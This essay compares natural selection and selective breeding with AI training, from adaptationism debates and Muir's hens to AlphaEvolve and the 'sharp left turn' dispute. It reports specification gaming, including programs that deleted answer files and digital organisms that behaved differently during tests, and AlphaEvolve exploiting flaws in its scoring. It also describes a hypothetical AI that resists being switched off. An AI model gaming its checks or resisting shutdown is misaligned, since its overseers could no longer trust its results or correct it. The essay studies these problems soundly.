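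When other researchers tried a similar experiment on a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females were scarcer in this species, and that both results therefore fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if no careful study could count against it.

They also distinguished selection from improvement, using an example from Lewontin. Suppose a fish lays 100 eggs, of which two survive because food is limited. While a mutant that lays 200 eggs is rare, about four of its offspring survive, so the mutation spreads. Once every fish lays 200 eggs, only two from each batch survive again. Selection has doubled the number of eggs, but neither the fish nor the species is better off. If the extra eggs attract a predator, there may even be fewer fish.

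Gardner answers that adaptationism is a research method. Nobody who looks at real animals thinks they are perfect. Biologists work out what a perfect animal would do and use that as a prediction. If the real animal differs greatly from it, they have usually misunderstood something about the animal. This defence works well when the prediction is definite enough to fail, as with the number of eggs a bird should lay, but poorly for the bluebird studies, where each unexpected result only prompted a new story.

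### Grafen's defence

In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen set out to give "a secure logical foundation" to the idea that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing their fitness. He borrowed the mathematics economists use for rational choice. In his model, an organism has a set of possible forms or behaviours, and the best is the one with the highest expected fitness relative to the rest of the population.

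Grafen then proved several links between this picture and genetics. If every individual already has the best option in the set, selection has no differences to act on, and no other option in the set would spread if it appeared. The reverse also holds. If individuals differ in fitness, the genes associated with higher fitness become more common. His proofs assume no mutations and that an organism's two copies of a gene have equal chances of being passed on. The first version also left out social behaviour, which he later included by using inclusive fitness.

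Birch objects that a population's genetic makeup may not be stable even when selection has nothing to act on. A population in which everyone has one sickle-cell allele meets Grafen's conditions perfectly, but the next generation no longer has that makeup. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that Grafen's links would still hold in a world where such genetic obstacles were everywhere and animals were rarely well designed, so the links can't show that animals usually are well designed. Biologists who assume so are also assuming that such obstacles are rare, or that later mutations usually overcome them.

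That bet often succeeds. Birch suggests that where an animal's behaviour is close to the best available, biologists can ask which features of its breeding system and environment allowed selection to produce it. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept the technical difficulties and follow Birch in treating inclusive fitness as a useful framework for organising research. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives a reason why the approximation works. If complex organs evolve through many tiny changes, biologists can use inclusive fitness to judge whether each change is an improvement, even when the measure would be inaccurate for large changes.

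Even then, biologists have to count offspring carefully. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, selection can maximize a quantity only if the organism controls it and selection favours genes that increase it. A common informal version of inclusive fitness meets neither condition. Suppose a bird raises two chicks by herself and a third thanks to her brother's help. In the informal version, the third chick counts toward both birds' totals, which overstates the benefit of helping. In the exact version, it doesn't count toward the sister's total and counts as half a chick toward her brother's.

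The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection as one. A biologist can usefully describe a cactus as growing spines to protect itself, because the plant's parts mostly contribute to one end. Describing natural selection as pursuing a goal is more likely to mislead. Robert Wilson, reviewing Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), quotes Okasha's conclusion that adaptationism needs justifying "on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

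Natural selection counts as an optimization process because of what biologists observe, such as eyes that focus and wings that fly. No theorem guarantees that its results will rank high by a fixed criterion. The observations are enough to meet Yudkowsky's definition, which requires reliable results but not the best possible ones, though the reliability varies from trait to trait.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstraction

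Even if natural selection and AI are both optimization processes, they may not behave alike. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints an exchange about this problem. Hanson expected the arrival of machine minds to resemble the earlier jumps in growth that came with the first humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky, who thought in terms of optimization, would compare a self-improving AI only to the beginning of life, and only to judge how big an event it would be.

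On 19 November 2008, Hanson argued in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every comparison leaves out some details, and that what matters is "which abstractions are how useful for which purposes". His example was a hammer. Its volume and mass determine how easy it is to carry, its length and conductivity make it dangerous in a lightning storm, and its texture and colour determine how it looks on a wall. A mask with the same texture and colour is therefore similar to the hammer as a decoration, but that similarity can't be used to judge how easy the mask is to carry. Hanson thought research on innovation and economic growth had identified the features that mattered for machine minds.

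Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?", advising readers to "ask where the abstraction comes from". One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what its poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. He also noted that Hanson had forgotten the hammer's shape. A ten-foot pin has very little volume, but picturing how to pack it shows that it would be a nuisance. Choosing the right features therefore takes some understanding of causes. He wrote that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI is "very nearly to finish your ...".

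Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing his abstractions on other systems that grow as their knowledge grows, so the abstractions were not an arbitrary list of past events.

Yudkowsky's question is a good one, but it applies equally to "optimization process". That category came from comparing natural selection with human design, and placing AI in it also comes close to finishing a thesis. The category had also been tested far less than Hanson claimed the economics of growth had been. Yudkowsky defended his approach by saying that he reasoned from causes and did not extrapolate from similar events. He argued that someone who understood atoms could in principle have foreseen life, although nothing like it had happened before, because life is a new arrangement of familiar parts. This argument supports his calculations about alleles, whose workings biologists understand,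 more than it supports forecasts about AI, since in 2008 nobody knew what the parts of an advanced AI would be or how they would fit together.

Hanson's test also works well on Yudkowsky's own category. Evolution alone is enough to disprove a claim about every powerful designer, even if it has little else in common with AI, but using it to forecast what AI will probably do requires causes that evolution and AI share.

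### Which lessons need a maximizer

The claim that power doesn't require a mind or kindness holds even if natural selection never maximized anything. Natural selection still produced brains without any intention, and the example of the elephant's painful death doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem.

Selection's failure to maximize strengthens the warning against expecting human-like behaviour. Someone who no longer believes that foxes spare the rabbits may still assume that a species gets better at surviving as it evolves, and the gulls and the all-male broods show that this assumption is also wishful. But to apply the warning, people need to know what selection favours in a particular case, and "maximizing fitness" is too vague for that unless they specify whose fitness is being compared with whose.

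Yudkowsky's contrast between slow evolution and fast engineers would be weaker if natural selection were a perfect maximizer. The contrast relies on alleles spreading slowly and on evolution not planning ahead, and both are true whether average fitness is rising or falling.

The lesson about condoms depends most on the idea of a maximizer. Yudkowsky described a single goal that splintered into a thousand desires, and Hubinger and colleagues compared natural selection to a training process that maximizes a score. Such a score always gives the same behaviour the same mark. Natural selection has no fixed rule like this when an animal's success depends on its neighbours or on which genes happen to meet in its offspring. Some of the gap between human desires and reproduction might therefore exist because selection never pushed steadily towards one target, and that part of the gap would tell us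 little about a process that does. A more modest version of the lesson still holds, because it requires only that selection favoured our desires in the past. Those desires spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and we can now satisfy them without reproducing.

The prediction that selection will make AI systems more selfish could come true without average fitness rising, since the gulls become more thievish as their average fitness falls. But successful traits must persist from one generation to the next. Harris examined this requirement with a model in which each AI designs its own successors and people decide how much computing power each design gets. Successors may be nothing like the AI that designed them, and nothing prevents every AI from designing a worse one, so fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proved that it will instead approach the highest level any descendant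 can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

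## What changes when people choose what is selected for

A farmer decides which hens breed, which nobody does for wild foxes. Programmers have similar control in evolutionary computation, where a computer mutates candidate designs and keeps those that score best on a measure people chose. A farmer or programmer can select for kindness, or for anything else they can measure. In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), Yudkowsky warned that they may still not get what they want.

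### Breeding hens for eggs

The post's main example comes from a blog called GreyThumb. Until the mid-1990s, breeders usually picked the best individual animals of each generation, judging a cockerel by how many eggs his daughters laid. The method often worked well. Milk output per American cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has since doubled again. Egg production rose too, but the hens became so violent that farmers had to clip their beaks or cage them separately to stop them pecking each other to death.

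A hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours because her body is good at making eggs, or because she drives the others away from the food. Suppose a peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year, and a bully lays 30 more but makes every other hen in her cage lay 10 fewer. In a cage of 12 hens with one bully, the bully lays 230 eggs and the others lay 190 each. A breeder who keeps the best individual layers will keep the bully, but if every hen is a bully, each lays only 120 eggs. A breeder who keeps the best cages will keep the peaceful hens, because a cage of 12 peaceful hens lays 2,400 eggs in total and the bully's cage lays 2,320.

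Both breeders select for eggs, but they compare different units. William Muir, an American geneticist, tried group selection on White Leghorns in an experiment that began in 1982. He housed each cockerel's daughters together in one cage, then selected or rejected the family as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages.

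| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days of a hen's life | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total mass of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Among unselected control hens kept alone, 9.1 per cent died in a year, and by the sixth generation the death rate among selected hens kept together was about the same. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If the laying rate had stayed at 52 eggs per 100 days, longer survival alone would have raised the total from 91 eggs to about 181.

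Muir's method removed most of the advantage of bullying. A hen that laid more eggs by bullying her sisters lowered her family's total, which made Muir less likely to breed from that family. The hens in a cage were also sisters or half-sisters, so a hen with an allele for violent pecking often attacked birds that carried the same allele. Like Wade with his beetles, Muir imposed a kind of group selection that is rare in nature.

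Changing the unit of selection also changed the hens' behaviour, though Muir selected for survival and eggs, not directly for gentleness. In a companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected line with unselected hens and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks and housed either alone or in groups of 12. Yudkowsky's post gives death rates for three such stocks at 58 weeks: 20 per cent in the selected line, 54 per cent in the control line and 89 per cent in a commercial line with unclipped beaks. The commercial hens' higher death rate is what one would expect if selection for individual laying had made them more aggressive, but they also had different ancestors, so the comparison does not prove that selection was the cause.

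A reader of the post concluded that artificial evolution gives people exactly what they select for, even when they don't know what that is. A reply pointed out that even this wasn't true of the breeders, who had selected for eggs but would have got more by comparing groups. Another reader told a similar story, without a source, about a Swedish researcher who wanted more wheat per field and sowed only the largest kernels from each harvest. After five generations, his plants had only six giant kernels per stalk.

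### How much selection a person can apply

Yudkowsky also warned people who admire a butterfly against expecting evolution to make something as intricate for them. They start only "an evolution, with characteristics and strength that depend on your exact conjuration". Keeping the best tenth of a flock for ten generations amounts to about 33 bits of selection, while natural selection had 3.85 billion years to produce butterflies.

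A reader who worked in evolutionary biology thought Yudkowsky overemphasized how slowly evolution works. Life took most of its history to evolve multicellular bodies, probably because selection had seldom favoured them. Simple multicellular forms can evolve quickly under strong selection in a laboratory. In one experiment, a predator that swallowed single cells selected for prey that lived in colonies.

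Muir's results with hens support this reader's view, since most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. New alleles usually need hundreds of generations to spread, but Muir could use differences that already existed between families. A breeder can change a population quickly by making existing alleles more common. Yudkowsky was right, though, that 20 generations are too few to build a new organ, which requires mutations that have not yet happened.

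His other example, the energy company Enron, fits less well. By the post's account, Enron dismissed the lowest-rated tenth of its employees each year and gave the highest-rated large rises and bonuses. Traders could improve their figures by cheating or by undermining colleagues, and GreyThumb compared them to the aggressive hens. One reader objected that this was simply a bad incentive, which nobody needs evolutionary theory to understand. The arithmetic supports the objection, since removing one employee in ten amounts to only 0.15 bits of selection a year, or about 1.5 bits in a decade. Much of the harm probably came from employees who knew how Enron would rate them and changed their behaviour to suit, which hens can't do.

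### A circuit fitted to one chip

Evolutionary computation lets people apply selection for thousands of generations. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used it to design an electronic circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The tones were square waves, electrical signals that switch between high and low. Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the task would have been trivial with a clock or a few timing components, but he allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 logic cells, in one corner of a chip that software could rewire. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time.

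A string of 1,800 bits specified how the cells worked and connected. Thompson's procedure was as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The larger the difference, the higher the score.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining and mutating parents, with higher-ranked strings leaving more offspring.
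4. It repeated the test and the breeding for 5,000 generations.

Thompson's experiment required 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or about two weeks of testing. The whole run took two to three weeks, and he worked on something else in the meantime.

Choosing the measure took some skill. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to adjust the score so that circuits that merely passed their input to their output scored zero. Otherwise, slight measurement errors gave these useless circuits a small advantage, and the search could not move on to better ones.

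The best of the 50 random circuits produced a constant five volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500, the best circuit looked correct on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson then checked which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of those cells had no chain of connections to the circuit's output. When he held one of them constant, the circuit performed much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

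A human designer would have kept the parts separate to understand them. The search didn't require understanding, so any physical effect that improved the score could contribute. But the circuit depended on the test conditions. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

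Thompson got the circuit he had selected for, one that worked on that part of that chip at the laboratory's usual temperatures. To get a more reliable circuit, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was not certain this would work, because no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions.

### An oscillator that became a radio

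Paul Layzell had a similar surprise when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. He wanted a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second from ten transistors and no capacitors. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

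*a* + *k* × (*f*_min/*f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and *k* is a constant. The middle factor rewards a steady frequency and the last rewards one close to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds or so that each test lasted. The formula did not distinguish a signal the circuit generated from one it picked up, and the reward Layzell had added to get the search started also favoured amplifiers.

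Even some circuits that did oscillate depended on nearby equipment. One group worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell saw an advantage in letting circuits make use of their surroundings. The radio was a new kind of sensor that nobody had specified, and it could not have evolved in a simulation that left out radio waves.

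### When the score is met and the purpose is not

Simulations also have loopholes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories, some decades old, from more than 50 researchers. They compare choosing a measure for a computer search to breeding animals, and suggest that the most common surprise is that researchers selected for something other than what they intended.

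In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. He scored them by average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or wriggle like snakes. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained enough speed for a good score by falling over. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

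In another project, researchers used an evolutionary program called GenProg to repair software that sometimes failed to sort a list. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In a separate experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks.

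Charles Ofria's experiment is the most relevant to testing AI. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. After a while, copying rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones. This time, the organisms that spread performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms ran normally.

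Ofria's test deleted fast copiers that looked fast during the test and spared those that looked slow. It therefore selected for organisms that behaved differently in the test than outside it, though none of them planned to deceive him. This is a small example of how a safety test can favour systems that pass it without being safe.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results, so their collection can't show how often evolutionary computation goes wrong. Some of the surprises were good. One team searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground. They expected to find none, but the search produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. When the surprises were bad, researchers at least noticed them, and could usually correct the measure and run the search again.

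### Evolution with a language model writing the mutations

In 2007, Yudkowsky thought that computer evolution could sometimes match people at tuning a design with a few dozen parts but failed on larger problems because the number of combinations grew too quickly. Language models have changed this by replacing random mutations with informed ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes new versions. Separate code, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each version, and high scorers become the basis for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) used a fast model to try many ideas and a more powerful one to suggest better ones.

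AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code from a few thousand suggestions. Its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, evolved up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

Even with the better mutations, the system still exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, and the scoring code checks it at every thousandth between 0 and 1. The function cos(2000π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every point checked, even though it falls to −1 halfway between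 them.

People remedied this by working more on the measure and the instructions. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when an expert on the problem wrote the advice in the prompt. In one case, they told AlphaEvolve only that a better construction was possible, and it found one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and working out which scores led to valid solutions. Many requirements became clear only after the experts had seen early results.

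Unlike natural selection, AlphaEvolve does not depend on random mutations. Its language model can change several parts of a program at once for a reason. But AlphaEvolve still selects programs by their score, not by how well they serve the purpose behind it. A more capable source of variation may even find more flaws in the score.

### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Like breeders, AI developers choose what to select for. They decide which text a language model learns from and which answers earn a reward. Boudry and Friederich used the example of dogs to argue that guided selection need not produce selfish AI. The same example is also one answer to the argument about condoms.

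That argument judges people by how far they pursue inclusive genetic fitness, a standard nobody chose for them. Dog breeders wanted animals that behaved well around people, not animals that would maximize their descendants in every environment, and by their own standard they largely succeeded. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. AI developers likewise want a model that behaves well, not one that will do anything to raise its score, so a model that behaved well without trying to raise its score would be a success. Breeders can also preserve traits that would be fatal in the wild, such as a toy dog's size, so a developer might be able to instil gentleness that natural selection would have removed.

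The hens are an obvious counterexample, because breeders get side effects as well as the trait they select for. *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another case, chickens bred for meat that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. Their hearts, lungs and legs can't support such rapid growth, so they often die before then or can't walk. Farmers selected for growth, so the birds' suffering affected selection only where it reduced what the farmers measured. The elephant's last weeks made no difference to natural selection for a similar reason, but the farmers could have chosen a different measure.

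Side effects also follow from the way genes work, since one gene can affect several traits. Breeders estimate the change in an unselected trait as

change per generation = *S* × *C*/*V*

where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in the selected trait, *V* is the variance of that trait, and *C* is the covariance between the two traits that is due to heritable genetic effects. Suppose a breeder chooses hens that are one standard deviation above average in egg-laying, and measures both traits in standard deviations, so that *V* is 1. If *C* is 0.1 for eggs and aggression, aggression rises by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations, it has risen by a full standard deviation if *S*, *C* and *V* stay the same, and the breeder may never have measured it.

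A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought the hens gave a misleading impression of breeding, because few animals live so tightly packed, and breeders of cows, apples and wheat usually ignore such effects and still get higher yields every year. This is a good point about yields, but breeding cows had side effects too. The fertility of American Holsteins fell for decades as their milk output rose. It began to recover after 2003, when breeders added fertility to the index they use to rank bulls. Breeders can often correct a side effect once they have noticed it and can measure it.

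Breeding is a more hopeful comparison than wild evolution because it suggests that people who select steadily for a trait will usually get more of it. It gives much less assurance about anything they don't measure, or about how the trait will hold up in situations unlike those in which they measured it. Dogs have their good reputation because, for thousands of years, owners could see a dog bite and decide not to breed from it. Even a very bad dog can do only limited harm, so breeders were able to learn from their mistakes.

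## Whether training a neural network resembles natural selection

In the 2000s, writers arguing about AI used natural selection mainly as a contrast to engineering, because selection cannot plan ahead as engineers can. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky warned that engineers could lose this advantage. AI might arise through an "accretion of working algorithms", much as life had accumulated helpful mutations, and none of its makers would understand it as a whole. They would expect it to be friendly without being able to explain how it produced friendly behaviour, or even what they meant by "friendly".

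Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in expecting an AI to be friendly, since people who know they can't make one friendly have a reason not to build it. He pointed out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they stick to designs they understand. Researchers who build an AI by accretion, adding pieces without understanding how the whole works, give up this protection. Yudkowsky compared alchemists with the early researchers who expected training to make a layered neural network intelligent.

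Networks of that general kind now run the most capable AI systems. Developers choose a network's layout, its data and the score it should improve, and gradient descent sets the parameters. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published by Understanding AI, quotes the summary in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". The 2006 warning was right that people would build AI without understanding its inner workings, but wrong that they would do it by piling up algorithms by hand. Researchers instead used a general procedure that improves the inside of a network by measuring its output. Natural selection does roughly the same to animals, so evolution began to look like a model of how people build AI.

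### One step of each process

To train a language model, a computer gives the network a batch of text and has it assign a probability to each possible next token. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The computer then calculates how slightly increasing each parameter would change the error, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Later, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

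| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each allele is in a population | Every parameter of one network |
| Where changes come from | Chance mutations and the mixing of parents' genes | A calculation from the measured error or score |
| Feedback in one step | How many offspring each animal left | How a small change in each parameter would affect the result |
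| Who sets the conditions | Nobody | Developers, who choose the text, tasks and scoring |
| What comes between the process and behaviour | A genome builds a brain, which then learns for a lifetime | Nothing, since the parameters produce the behaviour |
| What survives to the next step | Genes and, in humans, some culture | All the parameters |

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that natural selection can find new ways for genes to build a body, while gradient descent only sets the numbers in a network layout that people have fixed.

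### A sum of squares in 1,000 dimensions

A simple problem shows how much the difference in feedback matters. It starts with 1,000 numbers, all equal to 1, and the goal is to make the sum of their squares as small as possible. The numbers stand for a network's parameters and the sum for its error, which starts at 1,000 and can't go below 0.

The derivative of *x*² is 2*x*. If each step of gradient descent subtracts 5 per cent of the derivative from each number, it multiplies every number by 0.9 and the sum of their squares by 0.81. After 66 steps, the sum is less than a millionth of its original value.

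Random mutation instead adds a small random amount to every number and keeps the result only if the sum is lower. Let *r*² be the current sum, σ the typical size of a change to one number, and *g* a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The sum then changes by about

2*r*σ*g* + 1,000σ²

The first term is random and is negative half the time. The second always raises the sum, because random changes to 1,000 numbers tend to push them away from zero. Larger mutations increase the size of both terms, but the second grows faster. The best value for σ is about 1.22*r*/1,000, which is 0.039 at the start. At that value, about 27 per cent of mutants are improvements, and the average trial, counting failures as no change, lowers the sum by only 0.04 per cent. Reducing the sum by a factor of a million takes about 34,000 trials, even if σ stays ideal throughout.

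With a billion numbers, random mutation would need about 34 billion trials, while gradient descent would still need 66 steps. Calculating a gradient takes a few times as much work as testing one mutant, but this hardly affects the comparison. A natural population tests many mutants at once and combines helpful ones through sex, so 34 billion trials would not mean 34 billion generations.

Mutation with selection and gradient descent tend to move in the same direction. Successful mutants also carry sideways changes, but these cancel out on average, so selection moves slowly along the path that gradient descent takes directly. Both methods end at the same place in this problem because it has only one lowest point. A large network has a vast number of parameter settings with equally low error on its training data. Networks with those different settings can behave very differently on other data,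 so the argument about AI is mainly about which settings training tends to find.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used human evolution as the main precedent for a forecast. He expected some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities reached far beyond its training, into physics, bioengineering and psychology. People had reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, and he thought an AI could make a similar leap. He also expected the AI's good behaviour to fail at the same time, much as our ancestors' hunger and sex drives served their fitness only until people became clever enough to invent contraception.

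Soares's explanation would apply to any kind of training. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, just as different sums follow the same laws of arithmetic, so almost any training pushes a system towards general ability. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals, since general ability is useful for almost any goal. Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025), quotes a similar argument from Yudkowsky that "reality hits back" when a mind's false belief leads to wrong predictions. A mind gets no such correction if its goal happened to fit the training tests but differs from what its makers wanted.

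Soares illustrated the forecast with an invented company called OpenMind. Its AI follows goals described in English, lets certain characters remove it from video games, avoids strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. Its training against believing comforting falsehoods still works, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

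On this view, good behaviour before the leap is weak evidence about behaviour after it. Soares said in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he wrote, but this doesn't mean that a much cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing to replace its hunger with calculations about fitness. He said a real theory of intelligence could change his mind, and AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp turn might too, though he could not say which levels. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient. He accepted that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and change how they train AI.

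### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the human leap in capability had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. They pass on only their genes, which selection changes very slowly. Humans began to teach their young, so some of each generation's learning survived.

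Pope estimated that a brain adjusting itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time selection takes to make one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. In his account, the human leap occurred because brains had been learning quickly all along and culture began to preserve what they learned.

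Pope saw no similar untapped gains for an AI, because gradient descent keeps its results at every step. To repeat the human case, he wrote, developers would have to build a learner whose own training objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that designed it used, and leave it unsupervised. He compared this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from its cars exploding.

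He pointed to experiments in which researchers built one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. OpenAI had also predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, which suggested that ability grows fairly smoothly.

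Pope also questioned the lesson about contraception, as he had the year before in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. He argued that modern people's brains have learned from modern surroundings since birth, although people often describe humans as having been trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two networks that share a design but learned from different data. They are poor evidence about what happens when a single trained network is given unfamiliar inputs.

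He did not rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data for themselves. But he expected either process to allow experiments along the way. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and made the testable prediction that no improvement would badly damage any of the techniques. One technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

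### The replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought Pope's conditions for a learner escaping control were too narrow. He thought a learner could escape if it were stronger, in the areas that mattered, than the process that made it. It would not have to be billions of times stronger, and no one would have to create it deliberately. Mowshowitz also thought AI systems that improve AI research would resemble people who teach other people, which was Pope's explanation for the leap in human capabilities.

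Mowshowitz added that if modern humans are fresh training runs on new data, their values depend heavily on the details of that data. Developers keep changing their data and methods, so that dependence should not reassure anyone about the next model. Pope could reply that developers choose the details, but he would then have to show that they can predict the results.

Mowshowitz's most general argument was that human history is some evidence for Soares's explanation. If civilization had grown slowly over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would have counted this against Soares, so the actual history must count somewhat in his favour. This is correct, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Pope's explanation also predicts a sudden human leap and people who ignore their fitness, so human history can't do much to decide between the two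 explanations.

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a loose comparison, but thought Pope's explanation for the human leap was incomplete, because people don't just pass on ideas but also judge which ones make sense and build on those they keep. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree, and that much would change when they could. At least in mathematics, AI systems that prove new theorems now go well beyond what people taught them.

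Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who plans the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to have as many descendants as possible, so she gives them a liking for sweet food, a dislike of pain and an interest in new places. The design works when she tests it in Africa. But when she returns in 2025, people drink Coca-Cola, explore imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Unlike natural selection, Ev can think ahead, but she could not have foreseen what people would choose because they have invented so many new options.

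The story is a reply to the objection that evolution failed only because it was stupid. Byrnes made Ev up, so her surprise is not evidence in itself, and he admitted that a cleverer designer might have predicted some of what she found. He also thought her long absence was an important difference from AI development. Developers can watch, test and change their systems, although he doubted that they could keep up with AI that was constantly inventing things.

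Byrnes also set out the opposing view. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, almost everyone is against making a super-plague, though hardly anyone knows how to make one. An AI that had learned human preferences could therefore apply them to technologies nobody has invented yet. This works only if the AI also cares about those preferences and keeps caring about them whatever else it learns.

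### What the 2025 book concedes

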